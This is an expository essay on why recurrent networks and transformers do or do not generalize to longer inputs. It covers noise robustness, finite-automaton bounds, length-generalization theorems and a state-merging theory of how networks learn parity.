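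Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, determined exactly which languages a recurrent network can reliably recognize under Gaussian and similar noise. It can recognize a language only if, for some fixed r, the last r symbols determine whether a string belongs to the language, for every string of at least that length. A network can therefore recognize "ends with 0" but not "begins with 0", even if the designer chooses its size, all its weights and the noise parameters.

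Parity doesn't qualify either. Putting a 1 in front of any string of r symbols leaves the last r symbols the same but changes whether the number of ones is odd or even.

The proof rests on a small chance of complete forgetting. Because the noise can reach a wide range of hidden states from anywhere, there is some probability c > 0 that the next state comes from a fixed distribution, whatever the current state is. With probability c, in effect, one step wipes out everything the network knew. The distance between the distributions for any two histories therefore shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − c at each step, and after r further symbols it is at most

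(1 − c)^r.

Reliable recognition needs a distance of at least 2ρ, so the network fails once (1 − c)^r falls below that. Suppose c is 0.001 and we want 90% reliability, which makes ρ 0.4. Since 0.999^224 is just under 0.8, the network can't be 90% reliable on all strings of 224 and 225 symbols. If c is one in a billion, the same argument doesn't rule out 90% reliability until strings reach about 223 million symbols.

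So "eventually" can mean a very long time. As a rough model, suppose noise flips the stored parity with probability p at each step. The formula for flipped input bits then also applies to the stored parity. If p is one in a million, the answer is right with probability 99% at length 10,000 and 57% at length one million.

The one-unit network tolerates modest Gaussian noise well. If the standard deviation is 0.05, a disturbance exceeds 0.266 about once in ten million steps. The chance of at least one such disturbance in 10,000 symbols is about 0.1%, and a single one usually won't change the sign of s. Such a network could pass every practical test of length generalization under this noise, even though the theorem implies that it must eventually fail.

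Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, saw something similar in trained networks. They trained with Gaussian noise, using strings of at most 100 symbols. One task was to recognize strings that start with b and end with a, which required remembering the first symbol throughout. The networks stayed at 100% accuracy on strings of a million symbols. In a similar task, when they pushed the hidden states away from their usual clusters, the states returned within a few steps. This is consistent with Maass and Sontag's theorem, which gives no specific length at which memory must fail and concerns noise that never stops.

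The bounded-noise case is probably more relevant to an ordinary trained network running on a computer. Nobody adds Gaussian noise while the network reads its 10,000 symbols, and its rounding errors are tiny and bounded as long as its hidden state is bounded.

### Networks that can't correct errors

Some network architectures cannot have trapping regions for parity. The one-unit network corrects small errors because tanh bends. Near s = 0.96 the curve is so flat that one update shrinks a small error to about a sixth of its size.

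Some modern recurrent architectures, including state-space models such as Mamba, use affine updates, which multiply the hidden state by a matrix and add a vector, both of which depend only on the input. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) proved in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* that an affine network that preserves its states exactly can't correct errors in the directions that separate those states.

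To prove this for parity, suppose one hidden state stands for "even" and another for "odd". Reading two ones must return each state to itself. An affine map that leaves two points unchanged also leaves every point on the line through them unchanged. So if noise has moved the hidden state part of the way from "even" to "odd", reading two ones leaves it there, and further noise adds to the error.

The affine version of the one-unit network is s' = (1 − 2x)s + e. Without noise and with exact arithmetic, it gives the right answer at every length. If e is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01, the accumulated error after 10,000 symbols has a standard deviation of 1, equal to the distance from s = 1 to zero. The network then gives the wrong answer about 16% of the time. The noise-free network still meets the definition of a learned algorithm. A network can therefore have the algorithm without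 tolerating state noise, although that tolerance can be a reason why a network keeps working.

Chung and colleagues trained many architectures on sequences of up to 60 symbols and tested them on up to 1,000. A model passed at a given length if its accuracy was at least 90%, and they reported each model's best configuration. A tanh network and a network whose gates depend on its hidden state passed at length 1,000 on all three tasks: parity, counting modulo 6, and tracking the order of three objects as they swap places. Results for the affine models varied a good deal. For example, a one-layer version of Mamba that allows negative weights passed at 1,000 on parity but only at 100 on the other two tasks.

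When the experimenters added noise to the hidden state at step 20 of the three-object task, the tanh and state-gated networks reduced the error by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps. In the affine models, either the error grew or the whole hidden state decayed, erasing the memory along with the error. Accumulated error also predicted when the networks would fail. For each network, Chung and colleagues found the step at which the spread of hidden states for one arrangement reached half the distance to the nearest other arrangement. Across the affine models, this step correlated strongly with the longest length each model passed (0.87 on logarithmic scales).

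Parity is a weak test of error correction. In an affine parity network, each 1 reverses the sign of an existing error but doesn't change its size, so the network can keep answering correctly for a long time without correcting any errors. Success on parity at length 1,000 is therefore poor evidence of trapping regions. The three-object task isn't decisive either, since one two-layer affine model also passed it at length 1,000.

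### A robust network can run the wrong algorithm

The theorems imply that a noise-tolerant network in a bounded space is a finite automaton, but they don't determine which one. Suppose the capped counter from earlier, which stops at 10, rounds its total after every symbol. It is then an automaton with 11 states, each a trapping region around a whole number from 0 to 10, and noise of 0.4 at every step never moves it out of the correct region. It still wrongly outputs "even" after eleven ones, because the algorithm it carries out stops counting at 10.

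Trained networks may do this too. In *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, Blair and Pollack (1995) trained networks with two hidden units on small sets of examples from seven regular languages. The smallest automaton for one of these languages has four states. The network trained on it fitted all its training strings, but at the highest resolution Blair and Pollack used, it appeared to be a seven-state automaton. Their method merges states that behave alike, so the network had probably learned a different language that agrees with the intended one on the training strings.

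Three of the seven networks fitted their examples but never appeared to become finite automata, even after 10,000 passes through the data. After 371 passes, another had learned its examples but didn't behave like a finite automaton. One pass later, its weights had moved by only 0.004, and it matched the smallest automaton for its language.

The robustness explanation requires that the hidden states stay in their regions despite noise and that the transitions between regions be the ones the task requires. If both conditions hold for every region the network can reach, the network implements the algorithm, and for finite-state tasks such as parity the two explanations no longer differ.

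No finite automaton can perform a task that needs unbounded memory. For example, to check that a string consists of some number of ones followed by the same number of zeros, a machine has to distinguish every possible count of ones. *Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, describes how recurrent networks can still learn such tasks, using hidden states that keep moving instead of settling into a fixed set of regions.

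For example, a unit could start at 1, halve its value for each one in the input and double it for each zero. If the input has as many ones as zeros, the unit ends at 1. After ten ones, its value is about 0.001. Noise of 0.001 at that point is as large as the value, and ten doublings turn it into an error of about 1. With exact arithmetic, this unit counts correctly at any length, but any fixed amount of noise limits how far it can count.

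A counter can avoid the problem if its total can grow without limit. The plain counter, with rounding after every symbol, tolerates noise of 0.4 indefinitely and never runs out of states. The theorems don't apply to it because its hidden state is unbounded, which is impossible in a physical machine. In a bounded space, a network that counts can tolerate a fixed amount of noise or be correct at every length, but not both.

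## Why can robustness on short inputs not guarantee correct answers on arbitrarily long ones?

For any training length T, we can build a network that agrees with a correct parity network on every string of up to T symbols and tolerates the same noise, but is wrong on every string of T + 1 symbols. So we can't show that a network is right at length T + 1 using only its behaviour up to length T, because the same argument would apply to the network that fails.

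### Networks that fail just after the longest training length

One such network counts its steps. Take the one-unit tanh network from the previous section, which stays correct under any disturbance of up to 0.266, and add a unit c that starts at 0 and holds the number of symbols read so far:

c' = min(round(c), T) + 1 + e.

The network reads its answer from the sign of s as before, but it reverses the answer once the count reaches T + 1, so every answer is wrong from length T + 1 onwards. Rounding removes any disturbance in c smaller than 0.5, so noise of 0.266 in both units causes no error up to length T.

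Noise does not cause this failure. Because the count stops at T + 1, the network is a finite automaton with trapping regions, like the capped counter with rounding. One could build it from ordinary sigmoid units using Omlin and Giles's construction.

Another network can memorize the right answer for every string of up to T symbols by giving each string its own hidden state. For binary strings and T = 10, this takes 2,047 states, including one for the empty string. When an eleventh symbol arrives, the designer can send the network to any state that gives the wrong answer. The network can still tolerate noise of just under 0.1, because four units with values between −1 and 1 have room for 11⁴ = 14,641 separate states at that noise level.

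Trained networks can end up much like this one. When van Rossem and Saxe trained networks on too little data or with large initial weights, the networks fitted the training strings with a branching tree of separate states and scored at chance on strings of 100 symbols.

*On the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Temporal Extrapolation* (Cohen-Karlik, Ben David and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample for an even easier task, multiplying the latest input by a fixed number. The network is linear, and its d units work like slots in a ring. Each new input enters the first slot, every stored value moves along one slot per step, and the output depends only on the first slot. After d steps an input returns to the first slot, where it adds to the newest one and makes the output wrong. If the training sequences have at most d inputs, no input has time to return, so the training loss is exactly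 zero however many sequences there are. A network with ten slots is therefore perfect at length 10 but fails at length 11.

The same can happen when the task itself needs memory. *Learning Low Dimensional State Spaces with Overparameterized Recurrent Neural Nets* (2022) considers linear networks large enough that they can match such a target exactly at the training length yet differ from it on longer sequences.

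These networks are contrived, and training may hardly ever produce a hidden step counter. But that claim about training needs evidence other than robustness up to length T.

### A memory that fades

A network can also fail without any special mechanism. Consider

s' = 0.99(1 − 2x)s + e,

with s = 1 at the start. As before, the sign of s stores the parity. The read-out needs |s| to be at least 0.1, and we count anything smaller as a wrong answer.

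Without noise, |s| is 0.99^t after t symbols, which is 0.90 after ten. If a disturbance of 0.05 pushes s towards zero at every step, then

|s| = 6 × 0.99^t − 5,

which is 0.43 after ten symbols, still more than four times what the read-out needs. The network is therefore correct on every string of up to 10 symbols, even under the worst disturbances of this size.

It still doesn't solve parity. Without any noise at all, |s| falls below 0.1 at step 230, and the network fails from then on. With worst-case disturbances of 0.05, it fails from step 17. The amount of noise it can tolerate depends on how long the strings are:

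| Longest string | Largest disturbance the network tolerates at every step |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.084 |
| 50 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.0042 |
| 200 | 0.0004 |
| 230 | none (it fails without noise) |

This example counts against the idea that tolerance of noise on short strings carries over to long ones. An ideal network with a weight of 1 would keep s intact, but the fading network loses 1% of s at each step. Each loss acts like a disturbance of at most 0.01, well within the 0.05 that the network tolerates for ten steps. The losses add up because nothing restores s to its original size, whereas each update in the tanh network pushes s back towards its resting value.

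Training on short strings does little to prevent this. Without noise, any weight of at least 0.795 gives the right answer on all strings of up to 10 symbols. At length 10,000 the weight must be at least 0.99977, and only a weight of 1 or more works at every length. A network with a weight of 0.99 makes no mistakes on the training strings, so training has none to correct.

### Rare errors add up

In the fading network, an error builds up gradually and then appears on every string. Errors can also be sudden and rare. Suppose the stored parity flips by accident once in 10,000 steps on average, and nothing corrects it. The survival formula for flipped input bits gives these accuracies:

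| Length | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 57% |

A test on short strings could easily miss this. The network gets one in 1,000 strings of length 10 wrong, so it has a 37% chance of a perfect score on 1,000 random strings of that length. To be right 99% of the time at length 10,000, it would need a flip rate of about one in a million. At that rate, it would get only one in 100,000 strings of length 10 wrong, so we would need to test about 300,000 of them without an error to be 95% confident that the flip rate is no higher.

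More testing at length 10 doesn't always reveal errors on longer strings. Suppose a network computes parity correctly, except that it flips its stored parity whenever it has just read twelve ones followed by a zero. This pattern has 13 symbols, so it never occurs in a string of length 10, and the network gets every string of that length right. In a long random string, the pattern occurs about once in 8,192 symbols, so at length 10,000 the network is right about 54% of the time.

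### What a limit on the number of states adds

Guaranteeing correct answers at every length requires a further premise. One option is to show that the network has trapping regions with the right transitions between them, since the induction in the previous section then covers every length. Another is to limit how many states the network can have, which makes it possible to prove correctness at every length from its answers to short strings alone.

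The proof relies on a classical result about finite automata. If two automata with m and n states disagree on any string at all, they disagree on some string of at most

m + n − 2

symbols. To see why there must be some limit, run both automata on the same string and write down their pair of states after each symbol. There are only m × n possible pairs. If the shortest string on which they disagree had m × n symbols or more, some pair would occur twice. We could then cut out the symbols between the two occurrences and get a shorter string that ends in the same pair, so the automata would disagree on that string too.

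A finer argument gives m + n − 2. We sort all m + n states into groups by their output, then split the groups by the outputs after one more symbol, then two, and so on. If one round splits nothing, no later round can, because when two states first differ after k + 1 symbols, the states they reach on the first of those symbols differ after k. The sorting starts with at least two groups and can't produce more than m + n, so it ends after at most m + n − 2 rounds. If the two starting states are still in the same group by then, the automata agree on every string.

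For example, the parity automaton and one that outputs 1 whenever the last symbol was a 1 both have two states, so they must give different outputs on some string of at most two symbols. They agree on the empty string, on 0 and on 1, but on 11 parity gives 0 and the other automaton gives 1. If we know that a network behaves like an automaton with at most two states, correct answers on the seven strings of up to two symbols prove that it computes parity.

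Without such a limit, an automaton can be correct on every short string and still fail on longer ones, as the capped counter from the first section does. It has 11 states, so the bound is 11 + 2 − 2 = 11 symbols, and the shortest string it gets wrong is a string of eleven ones. An automaton that computes parity correctly on every string of up to T symbols is correct at every length if it has at most T states. With T + 1 states, it may be a counter that stops at T and fails on a string of T + 1 ones.

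The size of the task's own automaton is therefore not enough to determine how long the training strings must be for a guarantee. Van Rossem and Saxe write that the learned automaton must be equivalent to the task's automaton if the training data contain all sequences up to the length of the task automaton's size. For parity, that size is two, but an automaton that counts 1s and stops at 2 is right on all strings of up to two symbols and wrong on 111. Their conclusion also needs a premise from their theory of training, that hidden states merge only if they agree on all later outputs. Without that premise, the guarantee requires a limit on the size of the learned automaton, and the one they extracted had far more than two states.

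Robustness could provide this limit, but only if it held at every length. Suppose that noise of up to ε in each of k units never changes a network's answers, right or wrong, on strings of any length. By the packing argument from the previous section, the network then has at most (1/ε + 1)^k states, plus perhaps a starting state it never returns to. For one tanh unit and ε = 0.25, that is at most six states, including the starting state. If such a network answers all 127 strings of up to six symbols correctly, it computes parity at every length.

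With 20 units and ε = 0.1, the same argument requires correct answers on strings of up to about 7 × 10²⁰ symbols, which nobody could test. The premise is also much stronger than what noise tests at length 10 can show. The fading network passes those tests with noise of 0.05 but doesn't satisfy the premise at any noise level.

Limiting the network's size also rules out the ring of slots. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues proved that if the training sequences are longer than the number of units, every linear network with zero loss on their task gives correct answers at every length. In a linear network with d units, the effect of an input after more than d steps is a fixed combination of its effects after fewer steps, so if all the earlier effects are zero, the later ones are too. Training to zero loss on sequences of 11 inputs therefore rules out the ten-slot ring.

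### How long do the training strings need to be?

So far we have assumed a known limit on the learned network's size. Such a limit can also come from a learner's bias toward simple hypotheses. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) studied an idealized learner that receives every string of up to N symbols with its correct label and returns the simplest hypothesis that fits them all. If the target is an automaton with c states, the learner never returns one with more than c states, because the target itself fits the data. By the classical bound, N = 2c − 2 is then enough to guarantee correct answers on strings of every length, which gives N = 2 for parity.

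No other learner can succeed on every target of the same complexity with shorter training strings. Below the necessary length, there are two different candidates that agree on all the training strings, and whichever one the learner picks is wrong if the other is the target. This is the same argument as for the step counter, except that the candidates now have limited size.

This learner works very differently from ordinary training. For a target with 11 states, N is 20, so the learner needs labels for about two million strings. Finding the smallest automaton that fits them is also computationally intractable in general, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. And without a given limit on the target's complexity, the learner has no way to determine whether N is large enough. For example, from strings of up to 10 symbols, it would return the parity automaton even if the target were the capped counter.

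For many other classes of hypotheses, a sufficient length exists but no algorithm can compute it. Chen and colleagues proved that a computable bound exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether two descriptions define the same language. If we could compute a sufficient length, we could decide this by comparing the two descriptions on all strings up to that length. Conversely, if we could decide equivalence, we could find every pair of different hypotheses up to a given complexity, search for the shortest string that separates each pair, and use the length of the longest of these strings as the bound.

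No algorithm can decide whether any two context-free grammars, sets of rules that can describe nested structures such as matching brackets, generate the same strings. For each limit on grammar size, some finite training length is enough to tell apart all grammars that generate different strings, because there are only finitely many grammars within the limit. But as the limit grows, this length eventually exceeds every computable function of it.

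The same problem affects models of transformers. C-RASP is a small programming language that researchers use to describe what transformers can compute. Its programs count the earlier positions that meet some condition and compare the counts. For programs with a single layer of counting, Chen and colleagues proved that strings of roughly T² symbols are enough, where T is the largest whole number in the program. For a restricted kind of two-layer program, they proved a bound that grows as a power of T, with an exponent that depends on the number of counts in the first layer.

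In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved that C-RASP as a whole has no computable length generalization bound, even with two layers. Their proof turns equations in whole numbers into programs. For example, to express x · y = z, a string can contain n copies of the letter x followed by m blocks, each with n copies of z and one y, so that it has n × m copies of z in total. With a few extra marker symbols, a program can check by counting that all the blocks have the right size.

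For any system of equations, Yang and colleagues joined such pieces into a program that accepts some string only if the system has a solution. If we could compute a sufficient training length for C-RASP, we could check whether the program accepts any string up to that length, and so decide whether the equations have a solution. No algorithm can do this for all systems, as the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem showed. The proof doesn't contradict the bound for two-layer programs, because that bound doesn't cover programs with constant offsets, such as "at most four more a's than b's".

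The result also holds for transformers that round their numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except in attention, the step that combines information from earlier positions. If a transformer rounds in attention too, a computable bound exists, but it is exponential in the transformer's size, and strings of exponential length are necessary in the worst case. For example, a one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can accept exactly those strings that contain at least 2^p copies of the letter a. If p = 20, then on all strings of fewer than 1,048,576 symbols it gives the same answers as a transformer that rejects everything.

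Yang and colleagues assume a learner that sees every string up to the training length and fits them all perfectly. They argue that the problem should be even harder with ordinary training on limited data, which is true if the learner has to succeed on every target in the class. But their theorems concern the hardest targets of each size, so they don't show that any particular task is impossible to learn, and a learner could do well on common tasks by favouring the right kind of solution.

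### When a short string can stand in for a long one

One group of theorems comes closer to supporting the robustness explanation. In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) studied "limit transformers", idealized models that accept inputs of any length. They proved that if two such models nearly agree on all inputs up to some length N, the models nearly agree on every input, provided that their special treatment of nearby positions extends only a fixed distance back. They gave values of N for one-layer and some two-layer models. The theorems compare two networks and assume only that the learner reaches near-agreement up to length N.

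In the one-layer proof, Izzo and colleagues replace each long string with a short one that contains the relevant symbols in nearly the same proportions. Both networks then give nearly the same outputs on the short string as on the long one, so a long string affects the network like a slightly altered short one. Robustness can explain length generalization only if long and short strings are linked in this way. Here the link comes from the architecture and the limits on its weights, and the necessary training length grows with the size of those weights.

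Izzo and colleagues also trained small transformers on tasks such as averaging the symbols at every p-th position. As the test strings got longer, the error levelled off, and longer training strings lowered the level it reached. Changing one symbol in a long string barely affects the answer in these tasks, but it reverses the answer in parity, so matching the proportions of symbols wouldn't be enough there.

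Guarantees about average error need the further assumption that long inputs resemble short ones in some way. If some symbols appear only in strings beyond a certain length, a network can do well on all shorter strings without ever seeing those symbols. Izzo and colleagues point out that this change could come at any length, so without such an assumption there is no bound on the training length needed.

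### Longer strings or more strings

Real training sets contain only a sample of strings, so the number of strings also matters. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, addressed both questions for transformers that round everywhere and whose only positional information is the order of the symbols. They first proved that if two such transformers agree on all strings up to a length C, they agree on every string. C depends on the sizes of the learned and target networks, so this guarantee also requires a limit on the size of the learned network.

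These transformers behave like automata that never return to a state once they have left it. An automaton for parity switches back and forth between two states, so the theorem doesn't cover parity. If we run the learner and the target side by side, any disagreement must appear after at most C state changes.

A random string may contain too few of these changes to reveal the disagreement. Suppose the strings are random sequences of two symbols and C is 10. In the worst case the theorem allows for, each new symbol causes a change with probability ½. On average, only one in 1,024 ten-symbol strings then contains ten changes, while 59% of twenty-symbol strings contain at least ten. Doubling the length therefore cuts the number of strings needed for the same guarantee by a factor of about 600. For strings shorter than C, the theorem gives no guarantee, however many there are.

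Henry and colleagues proved these results for two idealized learners. One returns any transformer of a given size that fits the training set perfectly, while the other tries random weights until it finds some that fit. The constants in the bounds are too large to give realistic numbers for actual networks, so the experiments test only the general pattern. The experimenters trained ordinary transformers by gradient descent, kept those with perfect training accuracy, and tested them on strings five times as long as those in training. Longer training strings could greatly reduce the number of strings needed, as the theory predicts. More complex targets required more and longer training strings.

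The learner's size mattered much less than the bounds suggest. A larger transformer can represent many more solutions that fit the training strings but fail on longer ones, yet training seems to have mostly avoided them. The networks that gradient descent finds therefore probably generalize better than the worst case among all networks of the same size.

Cohen-Karlik and colleagues proved that gradient descent can avoid such solutions in their linear task. Their networks have at least as many units as a training sequence has inputs, so solutions like the ring of slots exist. If the matrix that updates the hidden state starts out symmetric and the input weights start out equal to the output weights, gradient descent keeps them that way throughout training. If it then reaches zero loss on sequences of at least three inputs, and the fixed number in the task is positive, the network gives correct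 answers at every length.

In a symmetric network, the effect of an input two steps later is CA²B, which equals the squared length of the vector AB. Zero loss makes this effect zero, so AB must be zero and the input can't affect any later output. The ring of slots isn't symmetric, so gradient descent can't reach it from symmetric starting weights. In experiments, networks with ordinary, asymmetric starting weights also learned solutions that worked on longer sequences. The theorem involves no noise, so the preference for a general solution comes entirely from gradient descent and the starting weights.

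## Can a network learn an algorithm when no noise is present in training?

Experiments on parity suggest that a network can learn an algorithm without noise in training. Van Rossem and Saxe added no noise to their networks' inputs, labels, weights or hidden states, yet some of the networks learned a rule that works on strings a thousand times longer than those in training. Their theory of how this happens also contains no noise. Like the theorem of Cohen-Karlik and colleagues, it attributes the general solution to gradient descent and the starting weights. It applies to nonlinear networks but is only approximate.

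### From a lookup table to a finite automaton

The network had one recurrent layer of 100 ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The training set contained every string of up to 10 symbols. The weights started at a tenth of a common default scale, and gradient descent adjusted them over 1,000 passes through the data (epochs), using 128 strings at a time. Training used no regularization, which adds extra pressure towards small weights or simple solutions.

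At each epoch, van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton from the network. They ran the network on every training string and recorded its final hidden state. They treated two hidden states as the same if the distance between them was less than 1% of the standard deviation of all the hidden states. To find the automaton's transitions, they tracked which state the network entered after each further symbol.

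At first the automaton had only a few states, with arbitrary outputs, because small random weights give nearly the same hidden state for every string. As the network learned the training data, the automaton grew into a complete tree with a separate state for each string. This tree is a lookup table and does not specify what to do with an eleventh symbol. Around the time the training loss reached zero, states began to merge, meaning that different input histories came to share one hidden state. This state merger continued until the automaton was finite, in the sense that every transition led to an existing state.

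This is enough for strings of any length. Suppose the network reaches the same hidden state after 0110100101, one of the 1,024 strings of length 10 at the tips of the tree, as after the string 1. Both have an odd number of ones. If the next symbol is a 1, the network must then be in the same state as after 11, which is a training string. If every ten-symbol string has merged in this way with a shorter string of the same parity, we can substitute the shorter string each time the length reaches ten. After 10,000 symbols, the hidden state is still the same as after some training string with the right parity, and the network classifies all of those correctly.

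The theory therefore predicts that the network should solve all lengths at once. Van Rossem and Saxe tracked the loss on strings of 25, 100, 250, 1,000, 2,500 and 10,000 symbols. The loss at every length stayed flat while the training loss fell, then dropped suddenly at the same point in training for all lengths. A network that only improved its memory would probably behave differently. For example, the fading network from the previous section needs a larger weight for longer strings, so if its weight rose gradually during training, it would solve shorter strings first. If the weight rose very quickly, however, the losses could appear to drop together, so the simultaneous drop is good evidence for state merger but not proof.

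Sudden generalization doesn't always last. In one of the two tasks that went badly in *RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages*, the network's accuracy on strings of 512 symbols reached 100% and later fell to chance. In the other, accuracy switched between 100% and 50% throughout training.

Van Rossem and Saxe describe their result as "infinite generalization", but tests up to length 10,000 can't establish that by themselves. He and Wu trained networks on inputs of at most 40 symbols. These networks use clocks with cycles of 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 steps, which all return to their starting positions together only after 15,015 steps. On two tasks, five of the six networks were right on every sampled input up to length 15,015. But across the sets of cycles that He and Wu tried, most networks eventually failed, at between 0.5 and 1.1 times the length of the combined cycle. The case that Van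 Rossem and Saxe's network computes parity at every length therefore depends on the extracted automaton as well as the long tests.

### Why gradient descent pulls histories together

Hidden states have 100 dimensions, so two of them are very unlikely to coincide by chance. Van Rossem and Saxe's explanation relies on continuity. The strings 1 and 010 require the same answers whatever symbols come next, but the network may already answer correctly after 1 and not after 010. If the two hidden states are close together, moving the one for 010 towards the one for 1 also moves its answer towards the right one, because the output changes continuously with the hidden state. This reduces the error, so gradient descent tends to do it. The strings 1 and 11 need different answers, so moving their hidden states together would make the answers worse.

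To turn this into equations, they consider two nearby hidden states and assume that gradient descent can move each of them freely. They assume it can also freely adjust the function from the hidden state to the answer after each continuation, meaning each sequence of further symbols in the training data. They approximate this function as linear over the short distance between the two hidden states. In a real network, the same weights determine both the hidden states and these functions, and the theory ignores any interference this causes.

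Write |dh|² for the squared distance between the two hidden states and |dh(0)|² for its starting value. The distance ends up at

|dh|² = A_high/2 + √(A_high²/4 + A_low²),

where

A_high = |dh(0)|² − (N τ_y/τ_h) · S(0),

A_low² = (N τ_y/τ_h) · D.

N is the number of continuations that the two histories share in the training data. D is the average squared difference between the right answers for the two histories over these continuations. S measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to the hidden state. It is the average squared difference between the network's two predictions, divided by |dh|², and S(0) is its starting value. The constants τ_h and τ_y describe how slowly gradient descent changes the hidden states and the output functions, so 1/τ_h and 1/τ_y are their effective learning rates.

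The two hidden states merge if the final distance is zero, which requires

A_low = 0 and A_high < 0.

A_low is zero only if the correct answers match after every shared continuation. If they differ anywhere, the square root is larger than half the size of A_high, and some distance always remains.

When two histories need the same answers, gradient descent makes the predictions agree both by moving the hidden states together and by making the output functions less sensitive to the difference between them. In the equations, each reduction in |dh|² comes with a reduction in S that is τ_h/(N τ_y) times as large. The condition on A_high describes which of the two reaches zero first. The hidden states merge if the distance reaches zero first, but if S does, the remaining distance no longer affects the predictions and gradient descent stops reducing it.

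For example, suppose that |dh(0)|² is 0.01, S(0) is 0.001 and the two learning rates are equal. With 5 shared continuations, S reaches zero when |dh|² has fallen to 0.005, so the states don't merge. With 20, |dh|² reaches zero when S has fallen to half its starting value, so the states merge. More continuations favour a merger because they all act on the same two hidden states, whereas each adjusts only its own output function.

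### How data and starting weights enter the condition

The approximate form of the condition replaces the starting values with quantities that an experimenter can control more directly. Two histories can merge if their right answers agree after every shared continuation and

C < N · G^(n−m).

G, which stands for the initial weight scale, is the average factor by which one update multiplies the distance between hidden states at the start of training. The theory assumes that G is below 1, so the distance shrinks on average. The length of the shorter history is m, and the length of the shortest shared continuation is n. C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture.

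The powers of G come from the number of updates. Each symbol in a history shrinks earlier differences by a factor of about G, so long histories start out closer together, and |dh(0)|² is roughly proportional to G^m. A difference in the hidden state must also pass through n further updates before it affects an answer, so S(0) is roughly proportional to G^n.

In the parity data, the shortest continuation has no symbols, because the network must answer immediately, so n = 0 and the right-hand side is N/G^m. If G is 0.5, this is 4N for histories of two symbols and 256N for histories of eight. If G is 0.9, it is only 2.3N for histories of eight. The theory therefore predicts that long histories merge more easily than short ones, and that mergers require enough data and small enough starting weights. Because C is unknown, it can't predict how much data is needed or how small the weights must be.

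### How well do the experiments fit?

Van Rossem and Saxe varied the initial weight scale and the fraction of the strings used for training. Every network fitted its training set, but accuracy on 30 strings of length 100 jumped from 0.5 to 1.0 once there was enough data and the initial weights were small enough. The number of states in the extracted automaton fell sharply at the same boundary. This is probably their strongest evidence, because networks that were equally good on the training strings either solved the longer ones or did no better than guessing, depending on whether their states had merged.

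Also consistent with the theory, pairs of strings merged only when the shorter string had reached a certain length. This explains the redundant states in the final automaton, since short strings can keep separate hidden states even when they always need the same answers. Some pairs of longer strings also failed to merge, perhaps because their hidden states never came close during training and the theory covers only nearby ones. The redundancy does no harm as long as enough pairs merge to make the automaton finite. Van Rossem and Saxe suggest that brains may have redundant states for the same reason, so different animals may learn different but equivalent versions of an algorithm.

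All 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every possible future output, as the theory requires. For the parity task, this is weak evidence for the theory. Almost identical hidden states produce almost identical outputs, so if the network makes no training errors, two strings that merge must have the same parity and therefore agree on all future outputs. Almost any network that fitted the training set would pass this check, whatever caused its mergers.

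A better test uses tasks in which two states can give the same answer now but different answers later. Van Rossem and Saxe therefore repeated the experiments on tasks defined by random automata with one to seven states. They report consistently similar results, and in the example they show, the learned automaton matches the task's. They don't report how many random tasks they tried or the success rates on them.

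The average distance between hidden states never decreased during training, so the mergers did not appear because all the states were contracting towards one point. The merging threshold was also a fixed fraction of the states' spread, so it would have shrunk with any such contraction. The linear approximation was reasonably accurate, as the linear term was on average at least ten times as large as the next term among pairs that merged. Replacing ReLU with tanh gave similar results. Adding a sudden jump to the output function did too, although it made training less smooth. Strict continuity therefore seems unnecessary, provided that moving two hidden states closer together brings their predictions closer on average.

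The basic theory doesn't explain why the network builds a tree first, because in its equations the hidden states of two strings that need the same answers move toward each other from the start. Van Rossem and Saxe therefore used a second version that lets both hidden states drift. The network applies its update rule eight times to a string of eight symbols, so a change in the weights affects that string's hidden state more than that of a two-symbol string. The two hidden states drift at different speeds and can move apart before they merge. In the experiment, this initial separation was more common when the two strings differed greatly in length. Pairs that first separated and then merged accounted for the entire fall in the number of states.

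### Does enough training data guarantee the right automaton?

Van Rossem and Saxe claim that the learned automaton must match the task's automaton if the training data include every string whose length is at most the size of the task's automaton. As the previous section showed, this claim depends on their theory of which states merge.

For parity, the merger condition supports the claim. Histories merge only if their current answers agree, and their answers will then still agree after the same symbols are added to both. If every ten-symbol string merges exactly with a shorter one, the replacement argument proves that the network is correct at every length.

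For other tasks, a gap remains because the condition covers only continuations that occur in the training data. One example is a network that must report whether the third symbol from the end is a 1, counting any missing symbols as 0. The smallest automaton for this task has eight states, so according to the claim, strings of up to 10 symbols should be more than enough. The right answer for both 0000000010 and 000 is 0. The first string already has the maximum length, so the only continuation they share in the data is the empty one, and the theory allows them to merge. But if the next symbol is a 0, the right answers are 1 and 0 respectively. A network that had merged them would be right on all its training strings and wrong on a string of 11 symbols.

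A merger is safe if the data include enough continuations to reveal any difference. *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) proves that, in an automaton with c states, c − 2 further symbols are always enough to tell two different states apart. Under the theory, then, strings at least c − 2 symbols shorter than the longest training strings can't merge wrongly. For parity, c − 2 is zero, so every merger is safe.

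Researchers can also check the learned automaton directly once they have extracted it. The one that van Rossem and Saxe extracted reduces to the two-state parity automaton, so it is correct at every length. The network itself may not behave exactly like the extracted automaton, because the extraction counts nearby hidden states as identical.

### Do transformers merge states too?

Van Rossem and Saxe looked for the same process in a one-layer transformer that learned subtraction modulo 96. The number of distinct hidden vectors showed no clear pattern of mergers. In the attention matrix, which determines how much each position draws on the others, the number of states rose and then fell, as in the recurrent networks. This pattern was fainter in the value matrix, another part of the attention mechanism, and absent from the key matrix, a third part.

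The result depends heavily on the threshold distance below which two states count as one. A much larger or smaller threshold gave either a single state or the maximum number throughout training. The task also uses fixed-length inputs, so it provides no evidence about length generalization.

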